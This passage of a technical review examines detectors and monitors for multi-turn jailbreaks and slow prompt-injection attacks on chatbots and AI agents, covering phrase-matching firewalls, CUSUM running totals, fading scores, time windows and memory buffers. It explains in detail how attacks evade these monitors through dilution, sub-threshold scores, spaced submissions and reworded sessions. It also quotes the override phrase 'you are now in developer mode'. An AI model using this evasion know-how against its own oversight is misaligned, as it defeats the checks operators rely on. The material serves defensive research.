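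Under the formula alone, a conversation with a single turn at 0.5 would score 0.95, because 100% of the turns match. The firewall avoids this by scoring only conversations with at least two user messages, but that minimum is too low to solve the problem. If someone opens with "you are now in developer mode" as a joke and then asks about the weather, the second request scores 0.725 and the firewall blocks it. If the same joke comes third, after two harmless messages, the score is 0.65 and the conversation continues.

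Corll's test included 60 conversations with one suspicious turn among three or four harmless ones, and the firewall correctly allowed them all. One match at 0.5 among four turns scores only 0.61, so these conversations were too long to expose the problem. The real conversations in the test also had at least three user turns. A live firewall scores a conversation at every request, so a test that scores only finished conversations would miss a false alarm at the second message. Raising the minimum to three user messages would fix this case but would let very short attacks through this layer.

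Harmless turns also dilute the score. In the last row of the table, four suspicious turns pass because six harmless ones came before them. A fifth suspicious turn would bring the score to 0.705, so the dilution only delays the block. Dilution is a bigger problem for a category with a weight of 0.3, because at least eight in nine turns must match for persistence alone to cause a block.

### What the test measured

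Corll tested the firewall on 588 attack conversations and 10,066 harmless ones. It caught 534 attacks (a recall of 90.8%) and blocked 121 harmless conversations (a false-alarm rate of 1.20%). Even at that rate, most blocked conversations would be harmless wherever attacks are rare. All the false alarms came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They included role play, fiction with authority figures, and ordinary discussion of what AI can do.

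The attacks were less realistic. Corll found no public collection of multi-turn prompt injections, so built all but the nine handwritten conversations from single prompts. Corll extracted 5,529 sentences from a large set of these prompts, choosing ones that fitted four of the firewall's categories. Of the resulting conversations, 179 stick to one category, 300 combine several, and 100 begin harmlessly and then escalate. Because the firewall already looks for these categories, the 90.8% mostly shows that the formula adds up matches well. It is much weaker evidence of how many real attacks would match.

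The artificial attacks also explain the most striking result in the paper. Corll tried different values for the *persistence factor*, the number that multiplies the share of matching turns. When it rose from 0.375 to 0.400, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the false-alarm rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. If every turn matches one category with a weight of 0.3, the conversation scores 0.3 plus the persistence factor. The change raised that score from 0.675 to exactly 0.7, so about 73 attacks crossed the threshold together. Real attackers are unlikely to persist so uniformly, and a test with more varied attacks would probably show a gradual rise in recall.

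Corll then chose 0.45 because it gave the best balance on these same conversations, so the main result is somewhat optimistic. A factor of 0.6 would have raised recall to 95.9% and false alarms to 1.51%.

Corll attributes 39 of the 54 missed attacks to conversations that matched only a category with a weight of 0.3. That doesn't fully explain the misses, because if every turn had matched, the conversations would have scored 0.75 and the firewall would have blocked them. More likely, at least one turn in each matched nothing, since three matches in four turns give only 0.6375. The other 15 attacks began with harmless turns that diluted the score.

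The firewall caught none of the attacks in two further collections, which are worded innocuously. SafeMTData has conversations that move gradually towards a harmful topic, and the other collection has attempts at social engineering. Corll excluded both from the overall figures because matching set phrases can't detect this kind of attack. Changing the formula makes no difference when every turn scores 0.

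### Letting a model read the conversation

A model can detect where a conversation is heading even if no message contains a suspicious phrase. *SafeDream* did much better on SafeMTData. Its detector passes the conversation through a seven-billion-parameter language model, turns the model's internal states into a risk score for each turn, and accumulates the scores. If the total is high but not yet conclusive, the detector simulates how the risk would develop after several more attacking messages and after several more harmless ones. A large difference between the two simulations triggers an early alarm.

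On SafeMTData, the detector had an F1 score of 0.904, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector raised the alarm an average of about one turn before the chatbot would have given a harmful answer, whereas guard models that judged each turn separately raised theirs too late. The simulation runs only in unclear cases and adds less than 100 milliseconds. But the false-alarm rate was 8.0%, nearly seven times that of Corll's firewall. Part of the difference may come from a harder test, because the researchers chose harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks.

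Conversation history can improve detection even if the detector stays the same. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests a detector on the current message alone and with the user's earlier messages added. In both cases, a single flagged turn was enough to flag the conversation. With the history, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 89.3%, and the false-alarm rate fell from 51.2% to 22.0%. But a service that flagged a fifth of its harmless conversations would still be unusable.

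More text doesn't always help, however. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested three guard models and one general-purpose model with both the full conversation and only its last five turns. None did better with the full conversation, and three did worse. The researchers think the harmless parts drowned out the signal. Their own detector, developed at the security company Highflame, instead updates a compact numerical summary after each turn.

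*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from another security company, Zscaler. It turns each message into a numerical summary, then learns which messages matter and how they relate. When the researchers replaced this second step with a plain average of the summaries, recall fell from 92.1% to 75.6% and false alarms rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. Averaging the learned summaries had a similar weakness to averaging risk scores, because the other turns diluted the few revealing ones.

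| Detector | Attacks / harmless conversations | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Peak + Accumulation* | 588 / 10,066 | 90.8% | 1.2% |
| Albrethsen and colleagues | 210 / 800 | 83% | about 3.5% (calculated) |
| Hu and colleagues | 5,856 / 8,182 | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in the same test | 5,856 / 8,182 | 78.3% | 5.8% |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable, because the others use different conversations. Even in that comparison, the Zscaler detector had an advantage, because Hu and colleagues had trained it on 98,626 conversations, some from the same collections as the test, although they removed duplicates. The detector reads only the latest 24 turns, including the chatbot's replies, while the longest conversation in the test had 102 turns.

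Test conversations can make a detector look better than it is. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, found that in one widely used collection, every attack has three user turns and every harmless conversation has one, so a program that only counted turns would get a perfect result. They also compared guard models on computer-generated and human-written attacks using AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard 3 scored close to 1 on the generated conversations but only 0.695 on the human-written ones, while Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997. However, the human-written attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections, so a detector might have recognised the style of each collection rather than the danger.

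### The cost of reading everything

Albrethsen and colleagues measured delays of 4 to 317 milliseconds per turn across ten detectors, including 19 milliseconds for their own. The slowest figures include network delays. These numbers are only a rough guide, since the paper lists one guard model's delay as 125 milliseconds in a table and 1,430 milliseconds in the discussion.

To save time, Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, gave guard models only the user's messages, combined into a single list. This cut an average conversation from 3,231 tokens to 173. Training on such lists raised Qwen3Guard's recall from 54.9% to 93.8%. But Nemotron's recall fell from 99.0% to 87.8% at best, and LlamaGuard's fell from 75.1% to 24.5%. Qwen3Guard's recall was also only 33.6% when the messages were marked with numbers instead of hyphens, so an operator would need to test each combination of model and format before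 relying on it.

Another way is to give everything a quick check and only the suspicious parts a careful one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes such a system, in which classifiers judge the chatbot's replies in the context of the whole conversation. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a lightweight probe of Claude's internal activity screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, and the system adds about 1% to computing costs. United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* reports that the probe passes on about 5.5% of exchanges. If the stronger check took 300 milliseconds, it would add about 17 milliseconds per exchange on average, though users whose exchanges were passed on would wait the full 300.

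The system refused 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for the previous version. The new rate is far below the false-alarm rates in the table, but it comes from ordinary traffic rather than test conversations chosen to resemble attacks, and it doesn't measure recall.

A proxy in front of another company's model can't use the same probe, because it has no access to the model's internal activity. It could use Corll's formula as a low-compute first stage and send high-scoring conversations to a stronger model. That should reduce false alarms from role play and fiction, but an attack in innocuous language would never reach the stronger model, because the formula would score it 0.

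## Adding up weak signals over an AI agent's actions

An AI agent that fixes a bug or books a trip may take dozens of actions, such as reading files, calling tools and opening web pages. A monitor can score each action for signs that someone is trying to misdirect the agent. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 644 attacks that unfold over many steps, and found that defences built for single exchanges often failed to stop them.

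Factory inspectors had a similar problem a century ago. They used a chart, devised by Walter Shewhart, that raised an alarm when one measurement fell outside set limits. This single-item check can be slow to detect small changes because it ignores past measurements, as Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain in *Quickest Change Detection*. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the measurements instead. His method, CUSUM, is the one mentioned earlier as a way to stop a contributor's good conduct from offsetting later harm.

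### Page's running total

After each event, the monitor updates one number:

new total = max(0, old total + score − baseline)

- *Score − baseline* is how much more suspicious the event looks than an ordinary one. A score above the baseline raises the total, and a score below it lowers the total.
- *max(0, …)* is the reset. If the total would fall below zero, it becomes zero.
- The *alarm level* is the total at which the monitor raises an alarm. It is separate from the threshold for a single event.

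Suppose the baseline is 0.43, the threshold for a single event is 0.50, and the alarm level, chosen only for illustration, is 0.5.

| Event | Score | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.46 | +0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.39 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.48 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.48 | +0.05 | 0.10 |
| 6 to 12 | 0.48 each | +0.05 each | 0.45 |
| 13 | 0.48 | +0.05 | 0.50 |

A single-item check passes all thirteen events, but the CUSUM raises an alarm at event 13, after ten events at 0.48. Unlike the formula in Corll's chat firewall, this total has no ceiling, so it can keep rising as suspicious events repeat. But events that score 0.41 add nothing, however many arrive. Harmless events in between lower the total, and three at 0.41 are enough to cancel one at 0.48.

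The last reset also helps anyone investigating the alarm decide where to start reading. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) describes a CUSUM that runs through the text of a single prompt and uses the last reset to estimate where an attacker's addition begins. In the table, the last reset is at event 3, so an investigator would start at event 4.

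Page's method is closely related to the sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. Wald's test adds up evidence one observation at a time and stops when the total is high enough to accept one explanation or low enough to accept the other. A CUSUM in effect restarts such a test whenever the total returns to zero, so it never stops with the conclusion that the stream is harmless.

### The sense in which CUSUM is optimal

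A lower alarm level catches attacks sooner but causes more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average of a noisy stream rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500. The change is too small to see by eye because the observations typically vary by about 1. A CUSUM with an alarm level of 2 detected it 60 observations later. An alarm level of 1 would have detected it sooner but also caused a false alarm at observation 112.

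In this theory, the false-alarm rate depends on the average number of observations before a harmless stream sets off an alarm, not on the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. CUSUM is optimal in the sense that no other rule with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay in detecting a change. The worst case combines the least convenient moment for the change with the least helpful observations before it. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM is approximately optimal when false alarms are very rare. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) proved that it is exactly optimal.

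The best rule depends on the goal. Xie and colleagues note that Shewhart's single-item chart gives the best chance of catching a change on the first observation after it happens.

The proofs also assume that the defender knows how scores are distributed before and after the change, that the scores are independent of each other, and that the change is sudden and lasting. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls the assumption of known distributions extremely oversimplified in practice. The other assumptions also fit an attack on an agent poorly, since it may consist of a few bad events scattered among ordinary ones.

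The optimal version adds up *log-likelihood ratios* instead of raw scores. These measure how much more probable a score is during an attack than in ordinary use. If harmless and attack scores follow bell curves of the same width, this amounts to subtracting the midpoint between the two averages from each score, instead of the baseline. With averages of 0.43 and 0.48, the midpoint is 0.455.

This small difference has a large effect on false alarms. Suppose scores vary independently around their averages, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the monitor subtracts 0.43, harmless scores are as likely to raise the total as to lower it, so the total drifts up and down at random. With an alarm level of 0.5, the monitor would raise a false alarm about once every 300 events. If it instead subtracts 0.455 and the alarm level is 0.25, ten events at 0.48 still set off an alarm, but false alarms come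 only once in several million events.

The drawback is that the defender has to guess how the attack will score. If an attack's events score 0.45, the total rises slowly when the monitor subtracts 0.43 but never rises when it subtracts 0.455. The best amount to subtract also depends on the length of the stream. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* reports better results on all six models tested when the monitor subtracted less than the standard amount. A single prompt is short, which probably gave false alarms less time to build up. Whatever amount the monitor subtracts, the baseline has to come from data that attackers can't influence.

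### A test with a fixed detector

In *Amplify, Don't Create*, Corll tested a CUSUM on runs of tool-using agents. The same detector scored every event, taking the higher of two scores, one from a simple text classifier and one from a comparison with known attacks. Corll fixed its threshold at 0.50 in advance, so any gain had to come from how the scores were combined across events. The detector was weak on its own because many attack events scored much like harmless ones.

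The results use *AUC* (called AUROC in the previous section), the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting as half. AUC measures how well a score ranks cases, but it doesn't depend on any alarm level, so it doesn't show how many false alarms an operator would get.

The first test compared nine attack runs with 40 harmless ones. The attacks were *concentrated*, so at least one event in each tended to score high.

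| What the monitor scores | AUC |
|---|---|
| Each event separately | 0.766 |
| Share of a run's events at or above 0.50 | 0.657 |
| Highest single score in a run | 0.828 |
| Highest CUSUM total in a run | 0.858 |

The CUSUM's AUC was 0.092 higher than that of single-event scores (95% interval 0.025 to 0.155). This is good evidence that scoring whole runs worked better than scoring single events, but weak evidence that adding up scores helped. Taking the highest score in each run gives about two thirds of the gain without adding scores. The CUSUM's further advantage of 0.031 may be zero (interval −0.033 to 0.100). Comparing runs with single events also favours run-level scores, because an attack run with several bad events gives the detector several chances to detect one. Corll expected CUSUM and the highest score to perform equally well on concentrated attacks, and made the slow attacks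 the main test.

### Four attacks against six controls

In the slow attacks, every planted directive scored below 0.50. The control runs had the same number of insertions, all harmless. Corll measured how much the insertions raised each run's highest CUSUM total. The runs chosen for the attacks already had higher totals than the control runs before any insertion (AUC 0.750), so comparing raw totals would have overstated how well the CUSUM detected the attacks.

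In the family of tasks that involved copying and uploading code repositories, Corll had four attack runs and six controls, which makes 24 pairs of one attack run and one control. The last column can be calculated from the published figures.

| Attack run | Rise in the total | Controls with a smaller rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.143 | 6 of 6 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 4 of 6 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 3 of 6 |

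The attack had the larger rise in 17 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.708. If the attack and control insertions were no different, a result at least this good would occur by chance about 18% of the time. That figure is probably too low, because the calculation treats the four runs as independent although they come from only three tasks.

Corll also checked whether a single high-scoring insertion could explain the result. The attack had the larger rise in a run's highest single score in only eight of the 24 pairs and tied in four, for an AUC of 0.417. This suggests that the CUSUM picked up several mild signals rather than one strong one. But Corll didn't test whether the difference between 0.708 and 0.417 was statistically significant, and with so few runs it could be due to chance.

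In the broader family of file and download tasks, the AUC was 0.167. None of the three attack runs raised its total, while the median control raised it by 0.0235. A monitor that relied on these rises would have flagged the harmless insertions before the attacks. Most of the attack insertions scored between 0.39 and 0.43, and the controls between 0.42 and 0.45.

Corll then tried baselines from 0.25 to 0.50, but none made the attack insertions add more than the harmless ones. At a baseline of 0.25, the raw totals had a high AUC of 0.889, but they mostly measured how long each run was. An ordinary event scoring 0.43 adds 0.18 at that baseline, so three ordinary events are enough to pass an alarm level of 0.5.

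### Why a sum can't create a margin

Corll concludes that adding up scores widens the *margin*, the gap between the scores of attack events and those of harmless events, only if the detector already scores attack events higher on average. If it scores them 0.05 higher on average, ten attack events will total about 0.5 more than ten harmless ones.

The general theory leads to the same conclusion. Xie and colleagues give a lower limit on the average delay of any detection rule, which CUSUM comes close to when false alarms are rare:

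delay ≈ ln(N) / D

N is the average number of harmless events before a false alarm. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of attack scores differs from that of harmless scores. For bell curves of equal width, D is the square of the gap between the averages, divided by twice the square of the standard deviation. With a gap of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03, D is about 1.4. If the operator accepts one false alarm per million harmless events, the delay is about ten events. Halving the gap to 0.025 increases the delay to about 40 events. If the two distributions are identical, D is zero and the scores can't reveal the attack, however long the operator waits.

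The gap therefore affects the delay more than the alarm level does. Widening the gap by about 40% would halve the delay, while getting the same reduction by lowering the alarm level would mean accepting a false alarm every thousand events instead of every million.

Accumulation helps detect slow attacks only when events score within a narrow range. An event that scores 0.50 or above triggers the single-item check, and one at or below the baseline adds nothing. Corll's baselines were between 0.43 and 0.45, so the range was 0.05 to 0.07 wide. A quarter of the insertions in the repository tasks scored between 0.46 and 0.50, but none in the broader family did. A better detector doesn't necessarily make accumulation more useful, because it also catches more events individually. When Corll replaced part of the detector with a better component, the gain from accumulation on concentrated attacks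 shrank from 0.137 to 0.092.

The conclusion applies to adding up scores, not to every use of history. A CUSUM of raw scores responds only to their average, so it would miss an attack whose scores had the usual average but came in an unusual order. A detector that reads several events together may also separate attacks from normal activity by a margin that is absent from the events' individual scores. A monitor needs this ability to catch a harmful task split into harmless parts.

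### What three or four tasks can support

The negative half of Corll's conclusion follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on the number of tasks. The claim that accumulation helps when there is a margin also has theoretical support, but the evidence that it helps with real agents comes from only four runs. The benchmark had four tasks of the right kind, and only three had enough suitable actions. Testing more AI models on the same tasks wouldn't make up for the shortage of tasks. Running four models on three tasks gives twelve results but still covers only three tasks, just as weighing three people four times each gives twelve measurements of only three people. Corll calls treating such results as independent evidence *pseudo-replication* and warns that it makes tests of AI agents look more conclusive than they are.

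Even a perfect result, with the averages for all three attack tasks above those for all six controls, would have been limited evidence, because it would happen by chance 1 time in 84. Any overlap would weaken the evidence, and Corll's most optimistic projection for a larger test had overlap, with an AUC of about 0.78 that depended largely on one task.

The test shows how accumulation could help, but not how often it does, by how much, or where an operator should set the alarm level. The largest rise in the test was 0.143, far below the alarm level of 0.5 in the worked example. With a baseline of 0.43, four events scoring just below 0.50 could add at most 0.28 to the total, so an alarm level of 0.5 would never catch such an attack. A lower level would catch more attacks but might also cause false alarms, since two of the six harmless controls raised their totals by more than 0.05.

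### Looking ahead when the total is inconclusive

*SafeDream*, the conversation detector from the previous section, combines CUSUM with a stronger way of scoring each turn. It gives each turn a risk r between 0 and 1 and converts it to *log-odds*, ln(r / (1 − r)). A risk of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2, and 0.99 becomes 4.6. The CUSUM adds up each turn's log-odds minus the average log-odds in harmless conversations. A single turn with a risk near 1 can therefore add more to the total than several doubtful turns.

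Log-odds are close to the log-likelihood ratios that the theory requires, and would differ from them only by a constant if the risks were accurate probabilities. But each turn's score already takes the earlier conversation into account, so the scores aren't independent. A suspicious message in turn 2 can also raise the scores of turns 3 and 4, and the CUSUM then counts it three times. *SafeDream* cites the proof that CUSUM is optimal, but the proof doesn't strictly cover this use.

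The detector starts the look-ahead described in the previous section when the total passes a set fraction of the alarm level. It then simulates sixteen continuations of three messages each, eight with attacking messages and eight with harmless ones.

| Test set | Recall | False-alarm rate | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| SafeDialBench | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 turns |
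| SafeMTData | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 turns |

The warning is the number of turns between the alarm and the chatbot's first harmful answer. The best competing method on XGuard-Train, a chatbot retrained to resist attacks, gave a warning of only 0.38 turns. Its recall and false-alarm rate were both slightly lower, at 85.4% and 5.9%.

These warning times depend on what counts as a harmful answer. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if two of three automated judges agreed that it was. *SafeDream*'s alarms on XGuard-Train come an average of 1.53 turns too late if one judge is enough, and 1.54 turns early if all three must agree.

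The researchers also removed parts of the detector to see what each one contributed on XGuard-Train.

| Version | Recall | False-alarm rate | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 turns |
| Without looking ahead | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 turns |
| Looking ahead at attacks only | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 turns |

Without CUSUM, the detector caught more attacks, and sooner, but raised many more false alarms. Adding up the scores in *SafeDream* therefore mainly stops one odd turn from causing an alarm, whereas in Corll's test it was meant to find attacks that no single score revealed. A higher threshold without CUSUM would also reduce false alarms, so the researchers would have had to compare recall with and without CUSUM at the same false-alarm rate to show that it improves the trade-off.

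Removing the look-ahead simulation raised the false-alarm rate from 7.9% to 10.2%, which is odd because looking ahead can only add alarms. The researchers probably also retrained the detector or changed its alarm threshold, in which case the drop in recall isn't due to the missing simulation alone.

In another comparison relevant to Corll's conclusion, a version that treated each turn separately had an AUC of 0.517, barely better than guessing, while the version that modelled the sequence reached 0.908. Shuffling the turns reduced the second version's AUC to 0.633. On these figures, most of the improvement came from reading the turns together and in order, before CUSUM added anything up. But the researchers also report a recall of 83.0% and a false-alarm rate of 9.8% for a detector without the sequence model, which is far better than guessing and hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.517.

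*SafeDream* needs access to the chatbot's internal activity, and the researchers tested it on only one chatbot model. Its simulated attackers pick messages at random instead of planning ahead as real ones do. Conversations in XGuard-Train average about five turns, so the results don't show how the total would change over an agent's run of several hundred actions.

A monitor designed for agents also adds up risk from a model's internal activity. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tests it on attacks that arrive all at once, which a running total might be slow to catch. The monitor caught every successful attack in one collection and an average of 70% in part of another, with false-alarm rates between 0% and 20%. One large score was enough to push the total over the alarm level. More forceful versions succeeded about twice as often but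 were no harder to detect, because they changed the model's internal activity more.

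## Attacks spread over many sessions and the memory needed to see them

A monitor that adds up suspicion over an agent's session usually resets to zero when the next session begins. If it raises an alarm at a total of 0.5, an attack that adds 0.3 in each of ten sessions never sets it off, even though the ten sessions add up to 3.

The agent's own conversation restarts too, so the attack has to build up somewhere else. Azarafrooz lists places where it can, including the agent's long-term memory, notes that several agents share, a database record, a file, a queue of scheduled jobs, and the attention of a person who reviews one ticket after another. Chu's survey counts an attack as cumulative across sessions only if it writes to the agent's memory, which leaves out most of this list. Many of these places keep no record of where a value came from. In one of Azarafrooz's examples, a secret from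 a settings file appears in a later session as ordinary prose in a weekly digest, and leaves the company one session after that, attached to a status update.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group it calls GTG-1002 used Claude to break into organisations. Each task the group gave Claude looked legitimate on its own, while the group's own software kept track of the attack across sessions. The operators claimed to be doing defensive security testing, but their sustained activity eventually led to their detection.

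Some monitors keep a memory, but only for one session. *ClawSentry* (2026) describes one that keeps compact records of actions it has blocked or put on hold, so that it can recognise a second attempt at the same thing with a different tool. These records don't help if the second attempt comes in a new session.

A monitor that works across sessions has to store some information about each source. The table compares four ways of doing this after a year. It assumes the monitor can tell which sessions come from the same source, but an attacker with several accounts would prevent that.

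| What the monitor keeps | Storage per source | What it forgets |
|---|---|---|
| One fading number | 16 bytes | All detail at once, and old scores gradually |
| The scores from the last seven days | About 1 kB | Everything older than seven days |
| The 50 most telling messages | About 0.4 MB | Whatever didn't stand out |
| The full log | About 32 MB | Nothing, until someone cuts it |

If a source sends ten messages a day, each about 8,700 characters long (the average in Azarafrooz's benchmark), the full log is cheap to store but soon becomes too long for a language model to read at once. By a rough calculation, at about 1,900 tokens per message, the log would pass a million tokens, the limit of the model Azarafrooz used, in less than eight weeks.

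### A number that fades

The cheapest memory is a running total that fades over time, as ratings do in Cairn. With a half-life of seven days, the monitor updates it like this:

new total = old total × 0.5^(days since the last submission / 7) + score

If a source sends one submission a week and each scores 0.3, the total goes from 0.3 to 0.45, then to 0.525, and settles at 0.6. At that point it loses 0.3 between submissions, exactly as much as the next one adds. In general, the total just after each submission settles at

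score / (1 − 0.5^(days between submissions / half-life)).

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at 1.

| One submission at 0.3 every | Total settles at | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.2 | At the fourth submission |
| 3 days | 1.17 | At the seventh |
| 4 days | 0.92 | Never |
| Week | 0.60 | Never |

The half-life therefore determines the slowest attack the monitor can detect, here one submission about every 3.6 days. A source that sends one every four days can send 91 in a year without triggering an alarm. A half-life of 30 days would raise the limit to about 15 days.

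A longer half-life also lets harmless scores pile up. If someone's daily submissions each score 0.1, their running total settles at 1.06 with a seven-day half-life, which is enough for a false alarm, and at 4.4 with a 30-day one. The monitor can avoid this by subtracting the baseline from each score, as a CUSUM does. But if the baseline is 0.1, a submission that scores 0.3 adds only 0.2, and with a seven-day half-life the monitor then misses an attacker who sends such submissions less often than every 2.3 days.

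Forgetting old evidence can also cause false alarms when that evidence favours the source. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) tested this in a detector that catches web users opening records they have no right to see. The detector collects evidence that an access is allowed, and this evidence loses weight until it expires. Slow fading, which left 86% of the weight at expiry, gave the same F1 score as no fading (60.4%). Faster fading, which left 22%, lowered F1 to 56.6% and raised the false-alarm rate to 33.7%, probably because the evidence of legitimate permissions had faded too much.

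### A window with an edge

A time window adds up the scores from a recent period, such as the last seven days, and ignores everything older. If the alarm is set at 1, four submissions scored 0.3 within seven days will set it off. A source that sends three a week, always on the same days, stays at 0.9 indefinitely and gets 156 submissions a year past the alarm. If the three were evenly spaced, the fading number would set off the alarm at the sixth submission.

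That comparison slightly favors the fading number, because a seven-day half-life gives a longer memory than a seven-day window. With daily submissions, the fading number reaches about the same total as a ten-day window, which would also catch three submissions a week.

The remaining problem with a window is its sharp cutoff. A score counts in full until it is seven days old and then not at all. Resetting the total each calendar week is worse. Three submissions on a Sunday and three the next day would give two weekly totals of 0.9 and no alarm, while the fading number would reach 1.7. However, an investigator can use a window to see which scores caused an alarm, which isn't possible with a single number.

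A window can also count actions instead of days. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes one that covers an agent's last 20 actions. If more than 30% of them broke a rule (at least seven in a full window), a language model checks every later action. An agent that breaks a rule in every fourth action stays at 25%, and a run of harmless actions pushes old violations out of the window. Other checks have already caught each of these violations, so the agent avoids only the stricter scrutiny.

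Like any sum of scores, a running risk score that decays over time or a total over a recent window misses an attack whose parts each look harmless. To catch such an attack, the monitor has to keep some of the text of earlier submissions.

### A test of three readers

Azarafrooz's benchmark, CSTM-Bench (April 2026), compares a model that reads everything with one that reads a small buffer. It has two sets of 54 scenarios each, with 26 attacks, one of each type, and 28 harmless scenarios per set. Every scenario includes a written policy that defines what counts as a violation by the agent. For example, a customer support assistant must never share credentials. On average, an attack has about four harmful messages in a log of about 26 messages.

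Of the 28 harmless scenarios, 14 contain only ordinary work. The other 14 stay within the policy but resemble an attack, for example by including a long run of routine approvals followed by a request for one more.

To make the harder set, Azarafrooz had a model judge each session of the easier set separately. Claude Opus 4.7 then reworded the sessions that the judge had flagged, with up to six attempts at each. It had to keep concrete details such as web addresses, file paths and tool names. It got 90 of 113 sessions past the judge, and in 12 of the 26 attacks no session then looked wrong on its own. (The paper also gives this number as 14, but its results imply 12.)

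Three readers, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, then tried to find the attacks:

- The *session judge* reads one session at a time and flags the scenario if any session looks wrong.
- The *full-log reader* gets every message in order and gives one verdict.
- The *buffer reader* also gives one verdict, but sees at most 50 messages.

A simple filter selects messages for the buffer. For each policy, a language model writes example messages that comply, and the filter turns them into embeddings. The filter admits a real message only if its embedding is further from the typical compliant example than 90% of those examples are. It then ranks the admitted messages by how unusual they are.

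| Reader | Recall, easier set | Recall, harder set | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, attack-shaped work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session judge | 100% (26 of 26) | 53.8% (14) | 21.4% (3 of 14) | 64.3% (9 of 14) |
| Full log | 88.5% (23) | 50.0% (13) | 0% | 50.0% (7) |
| 50-item buffer | 96.2% (25) | 73.1% (19) | 0% | 21.4% (3) |

The session judge and the full-log reader each lost nearly half its recall on the harder set, while the buffer reader lost about a quarter. The false-alarm rates are the same for both sets because Azarafrooz didn't reword the harmless scenarios.

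The judge had perfect recall on the easier set, but it also flagged 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios. Each scenario has about twenty sessions, and one mistaken flag in any of them is enough for a false alarm.

### Why more information did worse

The full log contains everything in the buffer, and even the longest prompt took up only 14.8% of the model's limit, so the problem must be how the model reads the log.

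Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution. In six attacks from the harder set, the judge still flagged at least one session, but the same model did not flag the full log. Each log looked mostly like authorised work with a few oddities, and the model had to give one verdict on all of it. Harmless turns similarly diluted the chat firewall's score.

But dilution doesn't explain the whole drop, because the full-log reader went from catching 23 attacks to 13 even though the harmless scenarios and most of the messages are identical in the two sets. The rewording presented sessions as approved work, such as a scheduled test or a compliance exercise, and this misled the model in a long log just as it did in a single session.

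The lists of missed attacks show that the buffer mostly helped by keeping suspicious sessions from getting lost among harmless ones. In 14 attacks of the harder set, at least one session looked suspicious on its own, and the buffer reader caught 13 of these while the full-log reader caught eight. Of the other 12, in which every session looked harmless on its own, the buffer reader caught six and the full-log reader five. The buffer therefore hardly helped with the attacks that most need a memory across sessions.

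Some independent evidence supports the idea that monitors can work better with less text. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two trained monitors within single sessions. Before each action, one reread everything the agent had done, and the other read a short running summary of the facts that mattered for security. Attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time with the full record and 8.3% with the summary. With the summary, the agent also completed more of its harmless tasks (94.4% against 77.8%), and the monitor read 7,000 tokens per task instead of 12,900. The attack success rates are all multiples of 1/24, so the difference may be only four successful attacks against two.

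Without training, the summary was useless because the monitor blocked every harmless task along with every attack. A summary can also be too short. When Wang and colleagues penalised length more heavily in training, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time, more often than when the monitor used the full record.

### Why a stable buffer is cheaper to read again

A monitor that checks every new message has to read its buffer each time. A language model can save part of this work by storing its intermediate calculations as it processes a prompt from beginning to end. If the next prompt starts with the same text, the model can reuse those calculations up to the first difference, but it has to redo everything after that point.

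Suppose a buffer has 50 entries. If only the last five change, the model recalculates those five and processes the new message. If a new entry goes in at the top, the others move down one place, and the model recalculates the whole buffer even though nearly all of the text is the same. Azarafrooz estimates that a buffer whose order is 95% stable costs roughly a tenth as much to serve as one that is 50% stable.

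The buffer in the test reached only 44% because it put the most unusual messages first, so its order changed whenever a new one arrived. A log in order of arrival does better on this measure because new messages only go at the end, but the log keeps growing. The saving also depends on the service storing the calculations between readings, which may not be worth the memory for a source that returns once a week.

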